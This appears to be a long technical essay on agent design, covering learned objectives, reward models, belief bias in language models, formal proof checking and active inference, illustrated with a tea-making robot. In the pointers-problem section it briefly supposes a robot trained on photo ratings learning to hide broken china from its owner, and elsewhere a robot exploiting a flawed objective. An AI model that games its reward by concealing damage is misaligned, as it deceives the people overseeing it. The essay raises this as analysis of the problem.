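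Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that are certain to survive translation. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model has a hidden variable that fully explains how the two are related. They prove that the first model's variable must be a function of the second's, whatever the second happens to be, if and only if the first variable meets two conditions:

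- Mediation: once you know the variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, and water that has settled to one temperature in a kettle is similar. You can find the temperature by measuring either end of the kettle, and once you know it, knowing the detailed state of one end doesn't help you predict the other. The second model's variable has to include everything the two ends have in common, so it has to include the temperature. The two-state kettle model lost the goal of warm water because it doesn't meet the theorem's requirements. Its "not boiling" state can't explain why both ends are lukewarm.

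The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. However, it requires the models to agree about X₁ and X₂, and agents often relearn because their old predictions were wrong. Few of the concepts that matter to people have been analyzed this way. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the usual choice of examples, which are gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like friendship or loyalty. For now, the case for a goal surviving relearning is stronger if the goal is about temperature than if it is about a comforting cup of tea.

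### The pointers problem

The robot's goal came from its owner, who also has a model of the world. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post, argues that what people value depends on hidden variables in their own models. They want a smile to be sincere and strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to appear so. The problem is to find out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model.

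Suppose the owner wants her tea in her grandmother's mug, but the original broke years ago and her sister secretly replaced it with an identical one. In the owner's model, the mug on the shelf belonged to her grandmother. The robot's model records only the size and shape of mugs, so it has no variable for whose they were. A better model would include their history, but then nothing in the flat would fit the owner's description. The robot will be wrong about the world if it plans with her model, but its own model may not contain the thing she cares about. The post's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

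A robot can't tell just by watching the owner whether she wants her grandmother's mug or any mug that looks like it, because her choices depend on what she believes about the mugs. It could conclude that any look-alike would do and buy her copies. A robot trained on her ratings of photographs might learn to hide broken china under the rug, since she can lower its rating only for damage she sees.

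According to the post, some concepts may not fail in this way. Trees form a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an agent with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

### Objectives that are themselves learned

The researcher Beren Millidge thinks the difficulty of specifying goals by hand makes it a poor guide to picture a capable agent as a planner with a fixed, replaceable goal, as theorists often do. Programmers who define a goal over observations have to know in advance what the sensors will register when the agent succeeds. If they define it over the agent's internal states instead, they have to understand concepts that the agent hasn't learned yet. Millidge concludes that capable agents will learn their objectives from examples, and that those objectives will apply to learned concepts and change with experience.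 The original *orthogonality is expensive* post adds that a fully replaceable goal is one extreme of a trade-off and has large drawbacks, and that humans and trained networks fall somewhere short of that extreme.

A planner can exploit errors in a learned objective just as it exploits errors in a learned world model. Millidge expects an agent that does this to behave incoherently, which would limit how much harm it could do, but the agent might instead pursue the flawed objective competently. For example, a robot whose objective assigns too much value to steam could keep filling the flat with it.

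Millidge's case against hand-written goals is strong, at least for goals like "a comforting cup of tea". But an objective can be learned and still be separate. We can check this with reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. Engineers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model has its own file, takes in text and outputs a number. But engineers usually start that training with a copy of a language model rather than a blank network.

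*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Each reward model scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as a question about the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models already showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

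The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers are a narrow measure of values, but the controlled comparison shows that the objective took part of its content from a network trained to predict text.

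These objectives pass some of the tests of separation and fail another. Their storage and interface are separate, and an engineer can swap one reward model for another without changing what the language model knows, which is enough to make the objective a channel. But the base model shaped the objective along with the preference data, so an engineer who starts from a different base model gets different values from the same data. The objective is no longer simple, and nobody can find out what it rewards by reading the preference data alone.

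A robot's learned objective might take the world model's internal states as input, in which case retraining the world model can break it, just as it would break a hand-written goal. If the objective instead has its own frozen network for interpreting camera images, it survives the retraining, but it is again a goal over observations, and a photograph on the lens might fool it. It can also misjudge genuine images. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of whether real robots had done their tasks. Even leading models varied widely in accuracy across robots and scenes, and small errors in the reward noticeably affected what robots learned from it. A smaller model trained specifically for judging did best overall, so training on more examples of success and failure can help.

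Examples also offer a practical way to carry a goal over when the ontology changes. Suppose the engineer keeps 500 photographs that the owner has labelled as good or bad tea. When the world model changes, she can run them through the new encoder and refit the objective without working out how the old categories relate to the new ones. The goal has to be refitted whenever the categories change, though the owner can still change the goal without changing the facts. The refitted objective will also recover only the distinctions that the photographs and labels contain, so it can't take into account whose mug the tea was in, which the photographs don't show.

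## Keeping logical reasoning apart from beliefs about the world

An agent with a goal and a world model still has to work out what follows from its beliefs. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, which depends only on its form. A conclusion is plausible if it fits what we already know, which depends on its content. Consider two premises:

- No addictive things are cheap.
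- Some cigarettes are cheap.

If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. It is invalid to conclude from the same premises that some addictive things are not cigarettes, even though that conclusion is obviously true. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, the premises could both be true and the conclusion would be false.

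A logic channel should accept the argument about non-addictive cigarettes and reject the other one. The tea robot needs this ability when its owner has unusual rules. If she says that nothing in the top cupboard is for drinking from, and the best mugs are in the top cupboard, the robot should conclude that the best mugs are not for drinking from, however odd that sounds.

### Belief bias in people and early language models

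People find this difficult. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments like the two about cigarettes. They told the students to assume that the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often the students said it did:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
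|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. Validity made a large difference only when the conclusion was unbelievable. The third experiment's instructions put more stress on accepting only what followed logically, but a strong bias remained. Psychologists call this effect belief bias. It differs from motivated reasoning, in which people favour conclusions they want to be true.

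*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for why validity affects people's judgments more when a conclusion is unbelievable. People may check the logic only when they don't believe the conclusion, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The bias doesn't seem to come from some people being logical and others illogical. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Sixteen students accepted one of these arguments and 16 rejected it. Nine of those who accepted it also accepted the other argument, as did eight of those who rejected it.

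*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that several early language models, like people, judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The models' most common error was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The effect depended on difficulty. On a simpler task, such as saying what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, the researchers detected no significant effect of believability on accuracy in either people or models.

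### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of this bias in the activations of ten newer models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and asked the models which were valid. In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements, such as "some dogs are cats", were true. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it judged validity with this accuracy:

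| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

A plausible conclusion raised accuracy on valid arguments by 39 percentage points and lowered it on invalid ones by about 31. The content effect is the average of these two gaps, which was 0.348 for this model. A content effect of 0 means that accuracy doesn't depend on plausibility, and 1 means that the model's answers depend only on plausibility.

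To find a direction for validity, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered. At each layer, they averaged the activations for all the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid

They found the plausibility direction the same way, from the statements that the model labeled true and false. They used the model's own answers instead of the correct ones to learn what the model treats as valid or true.

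Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the two models the study examined most closely, the average similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. For comparison, the researchers extracted directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one category contained another. The similarity of each to the validity direction was within 0.17 of zero.

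Because the plausibility and validity directions aren't perpendicular, pushing the activations along one also changes the reading along the other. If both directions have length one and their similarity is 0.6, a push of 10 units along plausibility raises the validity reading by 6. To test whether such a push changes a model's answers, Bertolazzi and colleagues added the plausibility direction when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, doing this at the most effective layer reversed more than three-quarters of the answers. Pushing along the validity direction also changed the models' judgements of whether statements were true.

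The similarity also helped predict errors. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. This is only a correlation, but the steering results show that the overlap can change a model's verdict. Some of the overlap may come from the answers themselves, because the researchers measured activations just before the model produced its answer, and "valid" and "true" are closer in meaning than "valid" and "harmless".

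Letting a model reason step by step reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 0.348 to 0.096, while accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. The similarity between the validity and plausibility directions didn't change significantly, and each direction could still steer judgements about the other property. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't settle why the content effect fell anyway, but their plots of one model's activations suggest a possible explanation. After step-by-step reasoning, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups, further from the boundary between them. Suppose a model accepts any argument with a validity reading above 0, and an implausible conclusion lowers the reading by 2. A valid argument that starts at 1 falls to −1, so the model rejects it. If reasoning first raises the reading to 5, it falls only to 3, and the model still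 accepts the argument.

### Reducing the bias inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of plausibility by editing the model's activations. They took its average activations while it judged validity, subtracted its average activations while it judged truth, and added 1.5 times the difference to a single layer whenever the model judged an argument. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable. The researchers chose the layer where the edit worked best, so these results may be optimistic. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also reports that steering a model's activations can reduce the bias and improve accuracy.

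Training can do more. In 2026 SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task in which systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, whatever their plausibility. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced real things, so that it could learn only from their form. It reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, on a scale where 100 is the maximum. (The competition used a slightly different formula from Bertolazzi and colleagues.)

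An effect that small may be noise. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated that a system with no bias and 98% accuracy would still show an effect of about 2.3 on the competition's 191 English test questions, because its few errors would rarely fall evenly across the four types of argument. A single trained network can therefore become almost unbiased, at least on syllogisms. But nobody can guarantee that its next answer will be correct, or that the training will help with other kinds of argument.

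### Using a separate program for inference

An external solver can give a guarantee about the inference. A language model translates the argument into a formal language, and an ordinary program then decides whether the conclusion follows. Kartáč and colleagues built such a system from a model with 4 billion parameters and Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. They also tested what happened when the same model did Prover9's job:

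| Who does what | Accuracy | Content effect (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, Prover9 decides | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model judges the original argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |

Translating the argument into formulas wasn't enough to remove the bias. The model did worse when it judged the formulas itself than when it judged the original argument. The formulas still used words such as "bird" as labels, so the model's prior information about birds may still have affected its answers. Prover9 treats those labels as arbitrary symbols. The model was very small by late-2026 standards, so a leading model would probably gain less from the prover.

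One of the competition's arguments shows how the process works. Its premises are that computers are never tablets and that all tablets are electronic devices. Its conclusion is that some electronic devices are not computers. In first-order logic, where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", this becomes:

1. ∀x (Computer(x) → ¬Tablet(x))
2. ∀x (Tablet(x) → Device(x))
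3. ∃x Tablet(x)
4. Conclusion: ∃x (Device(x) ∧ ¬Computer(x))

The third line is there because traditional logic assumes that each category has at least one member. A prover can test the argument by assuming that the conclusion is false, which means that every device is a computer. Any tablet is a device by line 2, so it must also be a computer. But line 1 then implies that it is not a tablet. This is a contradiction, so the conclusion follows.

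Kartáč and colleagues' system got this argument wrong because the model wrote the last part of the conclusion as NonComputer(x) instead of ¬Computer(x). A person can see that these mean the same thing, but a prover treats "NonComputer" as a new label with no connection to "Computer". The prover correctly found that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, although the original conclusion does.

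Some sentences also have more than one reasonable translation. One argument in the competition started with the premise "It is not true that any flower is a plant", added that all roses are flowers, and concluded that some roses are not plants. The conclusion follows if the first premise means that no flower is a plant. It doesn't follow if the premise means that not every flower is a plant, because all the roses might be among the flowers that are plants. The organisers intended the first reading, but the system used the second. A prover can derive the consequences of each reading but can't determine which one was intended.

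Of the system's 21 mistakes on 500 practice questions, Kartáč and colleagues attributed ten to wrong answers in the dataset, nine to ambiguities like this one and only two to the model's translation. But syllogisms are among the easiest arguments to formalise. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on the English task by using a language model to help extract each syllogism's form and a program to look up that form in a table of the 24 valid ones. A table like that can't handle an instruction such as "use the nice mugs unless the children are here".

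A prover doesn't check whether the premises are true either. Suppose the tea robot believes that the kettle is cool whenever its light is off, and sees that the light is off. A prover will confirm that the kettle must be cool. But if the bulb has blown, the kettle may be full of boiling water, and the robot can find that out only through its world model.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics suits this division of labour well because mathematicians agree on their basic assumptions and can state many claims precisely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

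On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, after answering four questions:

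1. Is the formal statement of the hypothesis correct? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem he had proved.
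4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof relies on no other unproved assumptions. Finding the proof took months of guided work with Claude. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers went through the whole exported proof in 28 minutes.

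If Claude confused plausible steps with valid ones, as smaller models do, this could waste time during the search but couldn't affect the verdict. Claude could use analogies, guesses and anything it remembered about number theory, because the checkers received only the finished proof. The translation problem also became much smaller, because experts only had to make sure that one short statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, rather than compare 17 million lines with an informal argument.

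OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, also shows why somebody has to compare the statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on how to interpret such code, estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who saw that the code passed Lean's checks might assume that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

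A checker can also have a bug that makes it accept a false proof, and Xena notes that Lean has had one. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

### The cost of formalising

A formal proof can be enormous. Another Lean proof, from Anthropic, contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. A project that theHigherGeometer describes checked the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 100 million, where nobody doubted it. The check took 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 processor-hours, or about 27 years on a single processor.

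AI is making it much easier to formalize mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with access to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that formalizing mathematics badly on a large scale could cause lasting damage.

An external checker can make a proof's conclusion trustworthy without making its reasoning easy for people to understand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the certification, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, but it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

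For a household robot, the main difficulty is writing the premises. A mathematician can start from definitions in Mathlib, but no library defines when a mug is clean enough or how little milk is too little. An engineer can formalise a few important rules, such as "an empty kettle must stay off", and check the robot's plans against them. To formalise everything the robot needs to know about kitchens, she would have to make thousands of vague ideas precise, and some of her definitions would be wrong.

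### When background knowledge improves reasoning

Most everyday reasoning isn't strictly valid. The tea robot presses the switch and concludes that the water will boil in three minutes, which is sensible but wrong if there is a power cut. In standard logic, adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid. If the robot's rule is that pressing the switch always boils the water, news of a power cut contradicts its beliefs instead of making it withdraw the conclusion. The engineer could add exceptions for power cuts, blown fuses, broken switches and so on, but she would never finish the list. A language model or a learned world model handles such cases more easily because it has learned what usually happens.

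Some systems combine language models with formal solvers. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) uses five language-model classifiers and a formal solver that breaks ties. This reserves the solver for difficult cases, but the other verdicts lack the solver's guarantee. If all five classifiers accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible, the solver never checks it.

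A conclusion's plausibility is also useful evidence about the premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that language models confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training data have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. They haven't tested this explanation, but if it is right, the association is reasonable to learn. It causes errors when someone asks what follows from premises that may be false.

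A robot can use evidence against a conclusion to revise its beliefs about the premises without confusing those beliefs with its logic. Suppose it is 95% sure that every carton in the fridge door contains milk, and 95% sure that the carton in its gripper came from the fridge door. Together, these premises imply that the carton contains milk. The probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false, so the robot should be at least 90% sure that it is holding milk. It then smells orange juice and becomes 70% sure that the carton contains no milk. The probabilities it gives to each premise being false must now add up to at least 70%, instead of 10%.

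The robot can use logic to work out that it has to trust at least one premise less, but not which one. It can use its world model to decide that, for instance by estimating how often people put juice in the fridge door. A robot with belief bias might instead decide that the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, and keep both of them. It would then still expect the next carton from the door to contain milk.

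## Designs that represent goals as predictions

Most of the agents described so far keep the goal separate from their predictions, in a list of goals, a cost function or a reward model. An engineer can instead represent the goal as a prediction. A robot designed this way makes tea because its model predicts that there will be tea on the desk, and it picks actions that will make the prediction come true. Evidence would overwrite an ordinary belief, and designers have several ways to protect this prediction from being overwritten. The method they choose determines how separate the agent's goals are from its factual beliefs.

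### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception, learning and action all reduce the gap between what an agent predicts and what it observes. The agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to observations. The designer adds a goal by making the preferred observations more probable:

p̃(o) = e^r(o) / Z

Here r(o) is the reward that another design would attach to observation o, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilde marks the distribution as biased. Suppose tea on the desk has a reward of 0 and an empty desk has a reward of −2. Since e⁰ = 1 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135, the biased model gives tea a probability of 1/1.135, or about 0.88, however rarely tea has appeared there before.

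The agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy G and prefers low scores:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

The distribution q is the agent's forecast of what the plan will lead to, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is low for plans that lead to preferred observations. Rosas and colleagues show that ranking plans by this term alone is the same as ranking them by expected reward, because ln p̃(o) is r(o) minus a constant, ln Z. If the kettle produces tea 90% of the time, using it scores 0.33. Waiting for a flatmate to make tea, which works 5% of the time, scores 2.03. Each score is the plan's expected loss, 0.2 or 1.9 points, plus ln Z, which is about 0.13.

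The second term favours plans whose observations will reveal something about the hidden state s. If the kettle is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the study, a look that shows which room it is in adds ln 2, or about 0.69 points. A belief-state planner also looks before it acts, but only if looking will improve its later choices enough to justify the effort. The active inference bonus covers every hidden state in the model, so this robot would also give up as much as 0.69 points to resolve an equally uncertain question unrelated to tea.

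Standard active inference agents also choose a whole sequence of actions in advance. Rosas and colleagues note that this can be suboptimal over more than one step, even with a correct model, and that a newer version avoids this by planning separately for each possible observation. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) found that an active inference agent eventually beat standard reinforcement learning methods at balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, but did clearly worse than a simple policy-gradient method at landing a simulated spacecraft.

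### A separate variable for success

Control as inference, which comes from machine learning, also turns choosing into predicting. It leaves the probabilities of observations alone and adds a variable 𝒪, which equals 1 when a step is optimal:

p(𝒪 = 1 | s, a) = e^r(s, a)

Rewards must be zero or negative here so that the result is a probability. The agent assumes that 𝒪 = 1 and infers which actions it probably took.

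A robot that chooses actions by simply assuming success can pick the worse option, and its goal can change its beliefs about what will happen. Suppose it can carry the tea slowly, which always loses 1 point, or quickly, which loses nothing half the time and 3 points when the tea spills. Going slowly is better on average, with a loss of 1 point against 1.5. But the probability of success is e⁻¹ = 0.37 for the slow trip and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻³ = 0.52 for the fast one, so the robot would favour the fast trip. It would also become 95% confident that a fast trip wouldn't spill the tea, when the true chance is 50%.

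Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) adopt the usual remedy in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. They hold the agent's predictions about each action's effects fixed and let the inference change only the actions. The two trips then get weights of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22, so the robot favours the slow one.

With that remedy in place, Millidge and colleagues conclude that the main difference between the two frameworks is where value enters the model. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the environment strictly apart from the agent's goals. Active inference gives up a degree of freedom, because the number for how much the robot wants to see tea replaces the number for how likely tea is. In return, the active inference agent explores purposefully, since its score includes a bonus for information. An agent using control as inference explores only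 by making its actions partly random, though when it can't see the state directly it also favours states that give clear observations, such as a well-lit kitchen. Millidge and colleagues compare the frameworks' formulas and leave open which framework is better.

### How far active inference merges goals and facts

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to merging prediction and planning, but it is debatable how far active inference agents merge them. According to the theory, perception and action both minimise the same quantity. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, argue that the most popular version instead estimates the state of the world with one free energy and chooses actions with another, and that only the second contains the preferences. In a different version, the designer multiplies the desired distribution directly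 into the world model, which is a special case of control as inference. The theory doesn't determine how to combine the desired distribution with the world model, and the proposed combinations behaved very differently in Gottwald and Braun's grid-world simulations.

Designs differ in whether the agent tries to match the desired distribution or to reach the most desirable outcomes. Suppose the desired distribution gives 80% to tea and 20% to an empty desk, and the robot can observe the desk perfectly. One plan always produces tea, and another leaves the desk empty 20% of the time. The unreliable plan matches the desired distribution exactly, so its divergence is 0, while the reliable plan's is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. A robot that minimises expected free energy therefore picks the unreliable plan. If it instead treated the logarithm of each desired probability as a reward, it would pick the reliable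 plan, which scores −0.22 against −0.50. The choices differ because expected free energy includes an information bonus, which is larger for the unreliable plan because its unpredictable result leaves the robot more to find out.

### Four ways to specify preferences

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much the form of the preferences matters. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right in four moves, without knowing at first what each action did. Of the 256 possible plans, six succeed. The researchers gave the agents either a hard goal, with nearly all the probability on one square, or a soft goal, which spread it over nearby squares as well. They also either specified an intermediate goal for every step, which they call goal shaping, or gave only the final goal. They trained ten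 agents of each kind for 200 episodes:

| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goals | All ten agents succeeded from episode 8 onwards | Slower to learn, with occasional failures later |
| Final goal only | Slower still, with a sharp drop around episode 50 | Much the same, but slightly more successes overall |

After the drop, at least 60% of the agents without intermediate goals succeeded in most episodes. They also learned more about the grid and found all six routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked. The preferences had no direct influence on the learning rule, but they affected what the agents learned about the world by determining where the agents went.

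The agents without intermediate goals sometimes gave failing plans better scores than successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the part of the score called risk, the divergence between where the agent expects to be and where it prefers to be. Suppose the goal square has a preferred probability of 0.9 and the other eight squares share the rest equally. If the agent is certain it will be on a wrong square, the risk is 4.38, but if it has no idea which square it will be on, the risk is only 1.71. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move spends three steps on wrong squares, so its total risk is 3 × 4.38 + 0.11 = 13.3. An untried plan scores better, with a total of 4 × 1.71 = 6.8, because the agent has no idea where any of its steps lead. With an intermediate goal for each step, the successful plan's risk would be only 4 × 0.11 = 0.4. The agents still reached the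 goal fairly often because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step.

These agents stored their preferences in a fixed distribution, apart from the learned table of what each action does. An engineer could therefore replace the preferences without changing the table, so in practice the preferences were a separate channel for goals. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, and that hard and soft goals correspond to sparse and dense rewards.

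### Predicting what a successful agent would do

A decision transformer predicts actions. Its designers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of past behaviour. Each step in a record contains a state, an action and the return-to-go R̂, which is the total reward from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_N

The network learns the probability of each action given the history and R̂. To use it, the owner sets R̂ to the result she wants, and the robot carries out the action the network predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model predicts which action would probably come next in a run that achieved the desired return, and doesn't estimate the action's value. *Decision Transformer* (2021) reported that this simple method matched or beat strong algorithms for learning from recorded data, although *ACT* (2023) says that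 it still performs worse than traditional algorithms.

The owner can change R̂ at any time, but it only specifies how much reward she wants. The records determine what earns reward, so if she wants coffee, an engineer has to recalculate the returns in the records and retrain the network.

Asking for a high return can also make the robot gamble. Suppose the records contain two ways of delivering tea. Carrying it carefully always earns 8 points. Sliding the mug across the floor earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. If the owner asks for 10 points, the network predicts sliding with certainty, because no careful delivery ever earned 10. Asking for 8 would make it predict careful carrying, but to choose that number she would need to know in advance that a 10 comes only from luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a proof that this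 kind of failure persists even with infinite data. The method is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the world is almost deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour and each return corresponds to a single best action.

Decision transformers can also have trouble combining parts of different records. Suppose one record shows a robot going from the hall to the kitchen and another shows it making tea in the kitchen. A planner that works backwards from the goal can join the two, but a decision transformer may fail to, because no single record shows the whole sequence.

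### When a predictor misreads its own actions

Some failures come from a model treating its own actions as evidence about the world. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an expert trader who always makes a profit because he knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall. A model trained on records of his trades that leave out what he knew learns that buying and selling both always lead to profit. When the model trades on its own, it buys or sells at random and expects a profit either way, but makes one only half the time. The expert's decision to buy was evidence that the stock would rise, and the model wrongly treats its own decision the same way.

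Language models can make the same mistake. For example, a model that has little evidence about who wrote a paper might output "Maxwell". It may then treat the name as evidence from a well-informed writer and base later text on it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) proposes that an agent should treat its own actions as causal interventions, so that it learns only from their effects. This requires a causal model of the situation. The problem doesn't arise if the records include everything that influenced both the expert's actions and their results.

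Douglas and colleagues tested another remedy, retraining the model on its own actions. They used a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting was fixed for ten switches but varied for the other five, and only the experts in the training data knew those five settings. The model learned that experts open the lock at the first attempt, so it overestimated the chance that its own attempts would work. Retraining cut the measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining couldn't supply the five settings that varied. A model trained on random play succeeded just 0.05% of the time, so the expert records were still very useful.

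A predictor can also be wrong about its own future behaviour. Douglas and colleagues devised a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that imitates those winners will also start with a heart two-thirds of the time. It predicts the winners' choices accurately but plays badly, because its first choice is based on the assumption that the later ones will be random, although it would actually follow a first diamond with two more.

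Retraining the model on its own wins can correct this, while adding more data of the same kind can't. Each round doubles the odds of a first diamond relative to a heart, so the probability of a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in games of this general type, repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy. They also trained a model on every possible game of noughts and crosses and had it play to win against a random opponent. When it moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They suggest that training language models further on their own outputs may improve them in the same way.

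The repaired model is more competent but also more specialised. In the card game, a model that had been through ten rounds would start with a heart about once in 513 games. If the rules then changed to favour hearts, its recent data would contain little about them. A world model trained without a goal would not have this bias.

### Goals as models of how things should be

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, starts from similar ideas in *On Goal-Models* (2026) but reaches a different design. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. This makes it possible to ask how far the present world is from the goal and which way to move, whereas a utility function only gives each world a score.

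Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can score almost any world, but usually by simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model, such as an architect's vision of a cathedral, includes how all the parts fit together, but it may not determine which of two bad cathedrals is worse. The architect can still work towards it, much as a rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each miss would be. Ngo thinks this steering works best near the goal. A schoolchild who hopes to run a large company first has to choose among very different plans, which requires some way to compare them.

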